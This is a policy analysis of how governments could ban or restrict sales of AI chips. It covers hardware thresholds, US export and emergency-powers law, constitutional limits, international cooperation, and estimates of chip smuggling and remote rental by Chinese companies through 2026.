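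The main argument against an exemption is price. Three RTX 4090s together match the TPP of an H100, and at launch they cost about $4,800 in total, compared with roughly $30,000 for the H100. But each has only 24 gigabytes of memory, and they have no fast links between cards. Chinese workshops have partly fixed the memory problem by moving 4090 chips to new circuit boards with 48 gigabytes. An exemption would therefore leave small groups with a cheap way to run or adapt AI models. Aarne and Petrie accept this because so many gaming cards are already in people's homes that restricting new ones would do little to stop such groups.

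They do suggest making new consumer chips less flexible. Game consoles already make it hard to run unapproved software, and a small tax on general-purpose chips or fast networking could encourage more companies to sell hardware like that. But consoles are not a perfect model. The PlayStation 3 at first let owners install another operating system, and in 2010 the US Air Force built a supercomputer from about 1,700 of them. Sony removed that feature the same year.

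### Limits on memory and links

Memory speed separates gaming cards from AI chips better than TPP does. The RTX 4090 reads its memory at about 1,000 gigabytes per second and the RTX 5090 at about 1,800, while the H20 reads at 4,000. A limit of 2,000 would leave out both gaming cards and cover the H20, which the TPP limit did not. It would also become outdated more slowly, because the memory speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs takes more than three years to double, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

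The United States has started to use memory limits. When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Intel told Chinese customers that chips would need a licence if they read memory at 1,400 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia later sold a second version of the RTX 5090D in China, with less memory and a memory speed of 1,344 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) offers a more lenient licensing process for sales to China if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It requires an independent American laboratory to test samples, so officials no longer have to rely on the maker's figures.

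However, that test counts only DRAM, the memory used in high-bandwidth memory and gaming cards. Some AI chips work without it. Groq's chip keeps the model's weights in SRAM, a faster kind of memory built into the processor, and reads them at roughly 80 terabytes per second, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole wafer, with tens of gigabytes of SRAM that it can read even faster.

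These designs hold much less data for their cost. Groq's first chip has 230 megabytes of memory, so a trillion-weight model at eight bits per weight would need more than 4,300 of them, compared with four of Nvidia's B300s. Cerebras's latest processor has 44 gigabytes, so the same model would need 23. But a buyer willing to pay for that many chips wouldn't need any high-bandwidth memory, so a ban on selling that memory wouldn't stop them.

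A DRAM limit would miss Groq's chip, although the chip's TPP of about 6,000 puts it in the top class of 3A090. Other chips do some of the arithmetic inside the memory. They can read data very fast with only modest computing power, so they might be good at inference despite a low TPP. A law would need separate limits on arithmetic and memory speed, including SRAM speed, and should cover any chip that exceeds either limit.

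Limits on the speed of links between chips make the most sense if the aim is to prevent large training runs. Gamers don't need fast links between cards, so they would lose little. But a determined developer can partly compensate for slow links, as DeepSeek did with the H800. It programmed 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication with other chips, according to ICLE, an American law and economics centre. That left fewer units for the model's arithmetic, but DeepSeek still trained a very capable model. Slow links also do little to prevent inference with a model small enough to fit on one chip.

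A limit on individual chips cannot stop someone from buying many chips just below it. Governments can also set a limit for a whole data centre by adding up the TPP of its chips. The November 2026 rule, for example, requires a licence to supply covered chips to a data centre that will provide companies from China and certain other countries with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, about as much as 758 H100s.

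## Finding the legal power to ban sales

Once officials have decided which chips to cover, they still need a law that lets them ban the sales. In the United States, the definition in 3A090 is part of export law, and most of the president's other economic powers also concern foreign trade or national defence. Those powers easily cover a ban on sales to China, but not so easily a ban on Nvidia selling to a data centre in Ohio.

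### Export law and domestic sales

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the president controls the export, reexport and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology subject to American jurisdiction. This power covers foreign sellers as well as American ones, according to the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* defines an export as a shipment out of the United States, a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer as a change in an item's user or purpose within one foreign country.

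None of these terms covers a sale between two companies in the United States. American officials can require a licence when a data centre in Malaysia sells its H100s to another company there, but not when a data centre in Ohio does the same.

The Act treats giving technology or source code to a foreign person as an export, even within the United States. This helps explain why the order on Claude Fable covered Anthropic's foreign employees there. But a finished chip is not technology or source code in the Act's sense, so a foreign company can buy chips for a data centre in Texas without the sale counting as an export.

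The government has very broad power over sales abroad. It could require a licence to export AI chips anywhere in the world and then refuse nearly all applications. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) considered this as a way to create an American monopoly on AI. It argued that the policy was unwise, partly because American companies need foreign sites with spare electricity, but did not dispute that officials could impose the requirement. Under the Act, officials should first consider the effect on the American economy and restrict exports only as far as necessary. Judges can rarely check whether they have done so, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Act from the usual rules on judicial review.

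### Emergency powers over foreign property

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 gives the president wider powers under stricter conditions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president can then prohibit almost any dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest", according to the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*.

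IEEPA can therefore reach some sales inside the United States. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based on it to ban sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company, including resale by American firms. A ban on Huawei's chips could work the same way. But Nvidia is American, and once it has paid TSMC for a chip, it is hard to name a foreigner who still has an interest in it. Government lawyers might point to Nvidia's foreign shareholders, but judges would probably reject that argument because it would put nearly every large American company under emergency powers.

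A president could do more by blocking imports. TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so an import ban would cut off most of the new supply to American buyers without regulating any domestic sale.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) makes this option look stronger, even though the government lost. Six of the nine justices held that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs and struck down the ones President Trump had imposed under it. But they gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the Act does allow, and they declined to define its outer limits. A president may therefore be able to block chip imports under the Act, though not to put tariffs on them.

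The justices disagreed about how to read such laws, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains. Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the government needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of exceptional economic or political importance. Three other justices also ruled against the tariffs, but based on the ordinary meaning of the words, and the three dissenters would have allowed them. An import ban on chips would certainly be important enough to raise the doctrine, since Roberts cited an earlier case in which nearly $50 billion was at stake, and Nvidia sells more than that in a quarter. But the ban would have better support in the text than the tariffs had, because IEEPA expressly lets the president "prohibit" importation.

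Showing a foreign threat would be harder. A president could declare an emergency over the Chinese army's use of AI, but keeping chips out of the United States would do nothing about that threat. If the president instead feared models trained in California, the government would have to explain how that danger came substantially from abroad.

The president could also use Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the president to "adjust" imports that threaten national security. It doesn't require an emergency, but the Commerce Department must first investigate, which can take up to 270 days. Presidents have used it for tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars, usually to make the country less dependent on foreign suppliers. Using it to reduce the country's supply of chips would be new, and companies would sue.

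IEEPA also has an exception for "information or informational materials", such as publications and films. Published model weights might qualify, but chips wouldn't.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies to purely domestic business. Under it, the government can require companies to accept its defence contracts and fill them before other orders, and it can pay firms to expand production (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). The government can also use the Act to demand information. President Biden relied on it in 2023 to order companies to report plans for very large training runs, above 10²⁶ operations (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, 2024). President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

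The government can also use the Act to tell private sellers whom they may sell to. In August 2026, it ordered American sellers of tungsten scrap and "black mass" (shredded lithium-ion battery waste) to sell only to American buyers for a year. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass, Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026) explains that a seller can ask for an exemption, for example if the material will return after being refined abroad. Customs officers may hold shipments while officials review them.

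A similar order could send AI chips to a list of approved buyers, but the government would have to justify it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market* (2014) requires the commerce secretary to find in writing that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet defence needs without badly disrupting the civilian market. The president must approve both findings.

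Officials might be able to make those findings if they planned to reserve AI chips for defence, since the chips are scarce and the armed forces want them. A government that wanted to keep the chips from everyone could hardly make the same findings, because the Act is designed to get goods to the people who need them for defence.

These powers are also temporary. They lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, and their next expiry date was 30 September 2026. Congress must have renewed them, because Trump used the Act to support oil production on 22 October (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). A reform bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April would make them less useful for a lasting ban, because it would limit government control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days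 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

The government also could not use the Defense Production Act to confiscate chips. The original law allowed it to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allows confiscation only of foreign property, and only when the United States is fighting or has been attacked.

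Presidents can't fill the gap by decree. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress hadn't given him that power. Friedman makes a similar point against Plan A, whose fictional president reorganises the country's data centres very quickly. Private companies own those data centres, Congress writes the laws and controls the money, and courts would hear the owners' claims. A general ban on sales between Americans would therefore need an act of Congress.

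### Commerce, property and speech

Congress almost certainly has the power to ban GPU sales. The Constitution lets it regulate commerce among the states, and selling chips is commerce. Judges have read this power very broadly. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress could ban patients from growing marijuana at home for their own medical use, because home growing could affect the national market.

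A limit on possession, such as the eight-chip rule, is slightly more open to challenge. In 1995 the Court struck down a ban on carrying guns near schools because it had too little to do with commerce. But in 2006 a federal appeals court relied on *Raich* to uphold the ban on possessing machine guns, even for a man who had built his own. A limit on AI chips should be easier to defend than that ban, because people can't build their own H100s.

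If the government collected AI chips, it would have to pay their owners. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and this applies to movable goods as well as land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for raisins it required growers to hand over as part of a program to support prices.

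A government that only forbids sales usually owes owners no compensation. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders challenged a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, including old ones that people had acquired legally. The Court found no taking, because the owners could still keep the objects, give them away or charge people to see them. If a law banned only the resale of H100s, an owner would be in a better position than the feather traders, because the owner could still earn money by running the chip in a data centre.

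A ban on both sale and use would leave the owner with very little. Courts would weigh the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the nature of the government's action. Owners of goods usually do worse in these cases than owners of land. In 1992 the Supreme Court remarked that owners of goods should know that a new regulation might make their property worthless.

Buyers waiting for chips would have an even weaker claim. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for a year, which prevented a customer from receiving steel it had ordered at a good price. The Court ruled in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) that the government had taken the steel but not the customer's contract, and owed the customer nothing. A cloud company with billions of dollars of chips on order could lose for the same reason. It might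 recover a deposit from Nvidia, depending on the contract, but it probably couldn't make the government compensate it for lost profits.

Opponents would also bring free-speech claims. *Bernstein* wouldn't help them much, because a chip isn't a publication. A better precedent for them is *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. A lawyer could argue that the same reasoning bars the government from singling out the machines that people now use to write, draw and make films.

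The free-speech argument would probably fail against a ban based on physical or military dangers. When a law restricts speech only as a side effect, the government normally has to show that the law serves an important purpose and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. The law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States passed a test of this kind in January 2025, even though 170 million Americans used TikTok to speak and listen. A chip ban would be harder to defend if its sponsors said they wanted to stop AI from spreading false or offensive opinions, because judges would then suspect that the real target was speech.

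Some states have tried to protect computing directly. Montana passed a "right to compute" law in 2025 that lets the state restrict private use of computing resources only for a compelling reason. Federal law overrides state law, so Montana's law wouldn't stop Congress from banning GPU sales.

Requiring owners to report what their chips are doing would raise privacy and trade-secret questions. Bernabei and colleagues recall the FBI's attempt in 2016 to make Apple help unlock a dead suspect's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone before a court settled whether Apple had to comply. A plain sales ban avoids this problem because officials need no information from inside the chips.

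### Machine guns and medicines

Congress has banned sales of privately owned goods before. Since 19 May 1986, American civilians have been unable to buy newly made machine guns. They can still own and trade machine guns lawfully registered by that date, but each transfer needs federal approval. Manufacturers can still supply the police and armed forces. About 175,000 older guns remain available to civilians, often for tens of thousands of dollars each because the supply can't grow.

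Congress avoided paying huge compensation by letting owners keep the machine guns they already had. It could do the same with AI chips. A machine gun from 1985 still works as well as it ever did, but an AI chip that old would be useless. The exempt chips would therefore lose most of their importance within a decade, provided the ban also kept out new ones.

Machine guns also show why the wording of a law matters. Bump stocks are attachments that let a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used them to kill 60 people in Las Vegas in 2017, officials reinterpreted the legal definition of a machine gun to include bump stocks and ordered owners to destroy them or hand them in. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out the rule because bump stocks didn't meet the definition Congress had written. Courts would probably also throw out a GPU ban if officials stretched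 an old statute to justify it.

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 is a better model for a law that has to keep up with technology. Congress sorted drugs into five schedules by their risks and medical uses, and let officials add drugs or move them between schedules. In an emergency, officials can control a new drug for two years while they study it, then extend the order for another year. A chip law could likewise let officials change a TPP or memory threshold without asking Congress each time.

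The drug law also controls supply. Manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and doctors must register and keep records of what they handle. Officials set an annual limit on the production of the most tightly controlled drugs. People can still get morphine in hospital, but nobody can legally manufacture it without permission. MIRI's treaty draft and Plan A would treat AI chips in much the same way. American law already has the necessary tools, though Congress has never applied them to computers.

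### How American law reaches foreign-made chips

An American ban would achieve less if TSMC could make the same chips for foreign designers. The United States addresses this with the foreign direct product rule. Under the rule, American export law can cover a foreign-made chip because of how it was made, even if it contains no American parts and never passes through the United States.

A seller needs an American licence if a chip meets two tests, one for how it was made and one for where it is going. A chip meets the production test if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Nearly every advanced chip meets this test, because the leading plants rely on machines from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and most designers use American software to lay out their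 circuits. The destination test depends on the version of the rule, which may name a country, a type of use or a single company.

The Commerce Department aimed a version of the rule at Huawei in 2020. TSMC stopped accepting new orders from Huawei that May and made its last deliveries in September, although both companies are foreign and the chips never left Asia. TSMC obeyed because it couldn't run its factories for long without American machines, spare parts and software. The rule is much weaker against SMIC, which already faces American restrictions and has the Chinese government's support. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world might break American law, but it has little hope of enforcing that inside China.

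The rule still applies only to exports, reexports and transfers abroad. It can stop TSMC from supplying a data centre in Dubai, but a president couldn't use it to stop Google from buying chips for one in Iowa.

Other governments can copy the idea. In October 2025 China announced that some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese export licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. It suspended the rule a month later after talks with the United States. Rare earths are metals that chipmaking machines need in small amounts, so a rule like this could give China some control over exports of ASML's equipment.

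### The other governments

The Export Control Reform Act itself requires the president to seek other governments' cooperation. Each of the main ones already has some power over exports:

| Government | What it can already control | Recent use |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's exports | Licences for some older lithography machines since September 2023, as well as for EUV |
| Taiwan | Exports of strategic high-tech goods | Huawei and SMIC added to its restricted list in June 2025 |
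| South Korea | Exports of strategic goods and important national technologies | Reviews of memory makers' technology transfers |
| Japan | Exports of chipmaking equipment and materials | Licences for 23 types of equipment since July 2023 |
| China | Exports, and in practice what its companies buy | Large firms reportedly told to stop buying an Nvidia chip in September 2025 |

The European Union has a common list of goods that need an export licence, but national governments decide on the licences and can add their own controls for public security, as the Dutch did for lithography machines. If one country banned chip sales within its own borders, it would have to justify restricting free trade with the other 26, so a lasting ban on sales within Europe would probably need a new EU law. The EU's AI Act regulates models, with stricter duties for those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations,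 but doesn't restrict chip sales.

The Dutch government has also used emergency powers inside its own borders. In September 2025 it invoked a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China retaliated by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and carmakers in several countries ran short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

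China's government would need the least new legislation to ban sales at home, because it can privately instruct its large companies. Its consent matters most for SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker CXMT, because American rules can hinder these companies but can't shut them down.

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could refuse to help even if the United States threatened to use the foreign direct product rule. The Carnegie Endowment warned that a worldwide American licensing rule might lead Japan and the Netherlands to delay or withdraw their own controls on equipment for China. It also called broad use of the product rule diplomatically and strategically risky. Friedman expects these governments to bargain for exemptions, access to technology and security guarantees. They would be in a strong position because the United States can't make another country's inspectors enforce a ban,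 even though it can cut off TSMC's supplies.

### World trade rules

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to ban imports or exports except in certain cases, but the WTO's main treaty on goods allows taxes on exports. Under the American constitution, Congress can ban exports but can't tax them, so the United States couldn't use a heavy tax to discourage chip exports, even though WTO rules would allow it.

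Governments usually defend export bans under the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). It lets a country do what "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in some circumstances, including during war or another emergency in international relations, or when the trade supplies armed forces. The United States insists that each country decides for itself whether the exception applies. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel disagreed and held that panels can review whether an emergency exists.

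China filed a World Trade Organization (WTO) complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022. Even if China won, the United States could keep the ruling from taking legal force by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which hasn't had enough judges to hear cases since 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. China could use trade law to argue against an American export ban and perhaps to justify retaliating, but not to stop the ban.

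A complete ban on sales inside a country would be easier to defend at the WTO than an export ban aimed at one rival, as long as it treated imported and domestic chips alike. France banned asbestos in 1997, and Canada, which exported it, complained to the WTO. The WTO's appeal judges upheld the ban in 2001 because France was protecting people's health. A government banning AI chips would need good evidence that they threatened human life, which would be harder to produce than the medical evidence on asbestos.

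An international ban could restrict trade with countries that don't join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, barred members from trading those chemicals with non-members, and every country eventually joined. MIRI's draft treaty would similarly keep AI chips from countries outside it.

Such an agreement could take a long time. Bernabei and colleagues point out that the United States proposed international control of nuclear material in 1946, but serious talks began only after a 1953 speech by President Eisenhower. The International Atomic Energy Agency's founding treaty took effect in 1957. The Montreal Protocol took effect much faster, less than two years after countries signed it. In the United States, a formal treaty also needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

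The table gives the likely legal route for each kind of ban, starting from American law as it stood in late 2026.

| Kind of ban | What the government would need | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exports to China or to every country | An order under existing export law | Very little in American courts |
| Sales abroad of foreign-made chips that depend on American technology | An order under existing export law | Other governments may refuse to help enforce it |
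| Imports into the United States | Probably an order under IEEPA or Section 232 | Showing a foreign threat, or surviving a challenge to a new use of Section 232 |
| Sales to anyone outside a list of approved American buyers | Possibly a temporary order under the Defense Production Act | Showing that defence needs require it |
| All sales between Americans | A new act of Congress | Few constitutional problems if owners may keep and use their chips |
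| Possession above a set number of chips | A new act of Congress | Compensation if officials take the excess |
| Production in every country | An agreement that includes Taiwan, South Korea and China, plus national laws | No state can impose it on the others |
| Very large training runs everywhere | An agreement between states, plus national laws on use and inspection | Privacy, trade secrets and countries that don't join |

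## Enforcing a ban across borders: US chip export controls since 2022

Export law is the only legal route to a ban that the United States has used on a large scale. Since October 2022 it has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and it has never allowed Nvidia to sell its newest chips there. The controls do not restrict most of the world's buyers, but they are the largest test so far of whether a government can keep GPUs from people who badly want them.

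### Four years of changing rules

The first rule, in October 2022, stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule was meant to keep China from buying advanced chips and from making its own for military use. The rule still allowed sales of the A800 and H800, and Chinese companies bought nearly 240,000 of them over the next year, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a study in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy.

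The October 2023 rule closed this gap. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, because firms were getting around the first rule through other countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. China then bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20 chips before April 2025. In arithmetic speed, these were equivalent to only 224,000 H100s, though for inference they were equivalent to more.

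In its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule. The diffusion rule of January 2025 required a licence to send AI chips anywhere in the world, with an exemption for 18 allies and caps for many other countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Companies had until 15 May to comply. Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, so its effectiveness was never tested.

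In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China. As a result, Nvidia could not ship $2.5 billion worth of the chips that quarter and expected to lose another $8 billion in the next, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Hopper GPUs are now dead to the Chinese market*. The US lifted the restriction in July, but China's government then restricted imports of the H20, and sales did not resume.

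In January 2026 the United States began considering H200 export licences case by case. This was a large concession, because the H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours strict controls, calculated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping them.

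The halt came a day after the government issued its strictest rule in years. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials think chips are likely to go missing. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but suppliers must report shipments to them every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule also formally repealed the diffusion rule.

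The other main part of the November rule requires suppliers to get a licence for data centres abroad that rent Chinese companies more than about 758 H100s' worth of computing power. If a data centre won't say who owns its customers, the supplier must assume they are Chinese-owned. The rule can apply even to chips installed years ago. Their owner needs permission to start renting them to a Chinese company on that scale (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

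### Smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers start from court cases and press investigations and then guess how much those missed. Grunewald and Fist, in a working paper for CNAS (2025), estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, but the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and estimates a total of about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which would be 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

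Epoch AI estimated its figure in two ways. Its researchers first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have left the legal supply chain, and assumed that these were about a quarter of the total. They based that rate partly on how often officials detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the second method, they estimated how many dealers sell banned chips in China and how many chips each one handles. The first method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000.

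The table compares the estimates in H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's conversions for the other two.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – | 13,000–599,000 (2024 only) |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The three estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for counting dealers. If CNAS was badly wrong about how much a typical dealer sells, the others probably are too.

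Customs records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' customs figures often differ for reasons other than smuggling, but rarely by a factor of six. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Two allegations account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases, which also includes a college student with six chips and several brokers with a few thousand each. In the larger one, American prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. According to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. The indictment also implies that at least half of the $2.5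 billion reached China in total. Most of these allegations have not yet gone before a jury.

The other big allegation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

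Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers to investigate. Singapore's authorities opened an inquiry in February 2025 and found insufficient evidence that the company's former chief executive had committed a crime, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). American officials confirmed in November 2026 that they were conducting a criminal investigation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month after scrutiny of his ties to the same former executive, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

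The case also raises doubts about Washington's enforcement. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, but the New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

By November 2026 the United States had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations, a small number for a trade worth billions of dollars a year. American officials can do little once the chips reach China, because selling them there is legal. They have to catch the chips on the way, with help from countries that earn money from the data-centre business.

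Still, enforcement has made banned chips expensive. Epoch AI found that dealers often charged one and a half to two times the normal price. In 2026 a rack of Nvidia's B300s that cost about $600,000 elsewhere sold in China for $2.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. A buyer would pay that much only if cheaper ways of getting the chips had become scarce. But a smuggler can make more than $2 million per rack at that price, so stricter enforcement also increases the incentive to smuggle.

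How much smuggling matters depends on the aim of the controls. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these institutions have ties to the government and the defence industry. That is too few chips to train a leading language model, but enough to run military simulations or a small specialised model. Border inspections are unlikely to stop every shipment of that size.

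### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. Data-centre owners in Singapore or Malaysia bought Nvidia's best GPUs legally and sold access over the internet. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* describes two of China's largest technology companies training their newest models this way. Tencent arranged to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia through Oracle, an American company.

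BIS could have restricted remote access earlier by attaching conditions to its export licences. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that officials chose not to because they didn't think it was an urgent threat. That view makes some sense, because a data centre in Malaysia can disconnect a Chinese customer within hours if the US government insists, whereas the government has no way to switch off an H100 in Shanghai. Renting out chips also produces income for American companies and their partners. But a customer who has trained a model can download the weights and keep them after losing access to the chips.

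By 2026 renting had become one of China's main sources of compute. The Institute for Progress estimated that remote access would supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. That is equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the same research. The think tank made this forecast before the November rule, which is meant to prevent that growth.

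Outsiders know less about rented chips than about any other part of China's supply. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they made up about a fifth of that supply in November 2026, down from more than a third in the newsletter's April estimate. The drop comes partly from a new estimation model, so Chinese companies weren't necessarily renting less. ChinaTalk argues that rented chips matter more than their share suggests, because they sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. Its estimate of the rented share rises to a third when it counts only compute suitable for training the most advanced models.

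Early signs suggest the rule has hurt Chinese AI companies. Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026, but a person familiar with the matter thought the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. If Moonshot AI lost all its overseas chips, it could go from a major release every six months to one every year or more, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. These are early reactions from people with an interest in the outcome. Companies already renting to Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

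Much of the rule's effect will depend on how BIS handles the applications. It expects about a hundred more each year and will decide them case by case, but it has not said what would count for or against an applicant. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips there. ChinaTalk expects officials to deal with this, and thinks the rule could add about six months to America's lead in compute if they enforce it.

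Nvidia has apparently set its own limit, telling cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese customers, according to a Tom's Hardware summary of Financial Times reporting. The limit covers only new deals, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it.

### Leaks from an open market

These leaks are a poor guide to how a ban on all GPU sales would work, because the export controls leave a huge legal market in place. If Epoch AI's middle estimate is right, about 3% of the world's AI compute went to China's black market, and nearly all the rest went to buyers who were allowed to have it. Smuggling can therefore start easily, with an ordinary order in a country where the chips are legal. Officials then have to pick out a few false customers from thousands of real ones.

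A ban on all buyers would remove the cover that legal sales give smugglers. If nobody could buy an H100, an order for 5,000 of them would be suspicious wherever it came from, and inspectors could concentrate on the few plants that make and package the chips. Smugglers would have to get them from those plants, from a buyer with a special exemption, or from data centres that already had them. Data centres are the most likely source, because they hold most of the existing chips.

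An international agreement would also change China's position. Its government now has no reason to stop the sale of smuggled Nvidia chips, because they help Chinese companies. If China had agreed to the ban, dealers who now advertise openly would have to hide from the Chinese police. The trade might survive, as Bitcoin mining has in China, but it would be riskier and smaller.

A total ban would make other parts of enforcement harder. It would give many more buyers a motive to cheat, including some of the world's richest companies, which now have every reason to obey. Closing a legal source also pushes buyers towards illegal ones. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in China in about three months while the United States was blocking the H20 in 2025. Demand on the black market seemed to fall when the restriction ended. If no chips were legally on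 sale anywhere, prices could rise well above the $2.8 million that a B300 rack has already reached in China.

The American controls are also weak evidence of how a steady policy would work. Officials closed one gap at a time, usually a year or more after companies had found it, and twice decided to allow chips they had blocked. They didn't require data centres to report their Chinese customers until the fifth year. Smugglers and cloud companies had time to adapt to each rule, and Chinese developers had time to stock up before the next one. DeepSeek bought so many Nvidia chips before the later rules that it could keep training in China when its rivals went abroad.

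### China's compute and its models

Even with these leaks, China has far less compute than the United States. ChinaTalk tried to add up every source in April 2026:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
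| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

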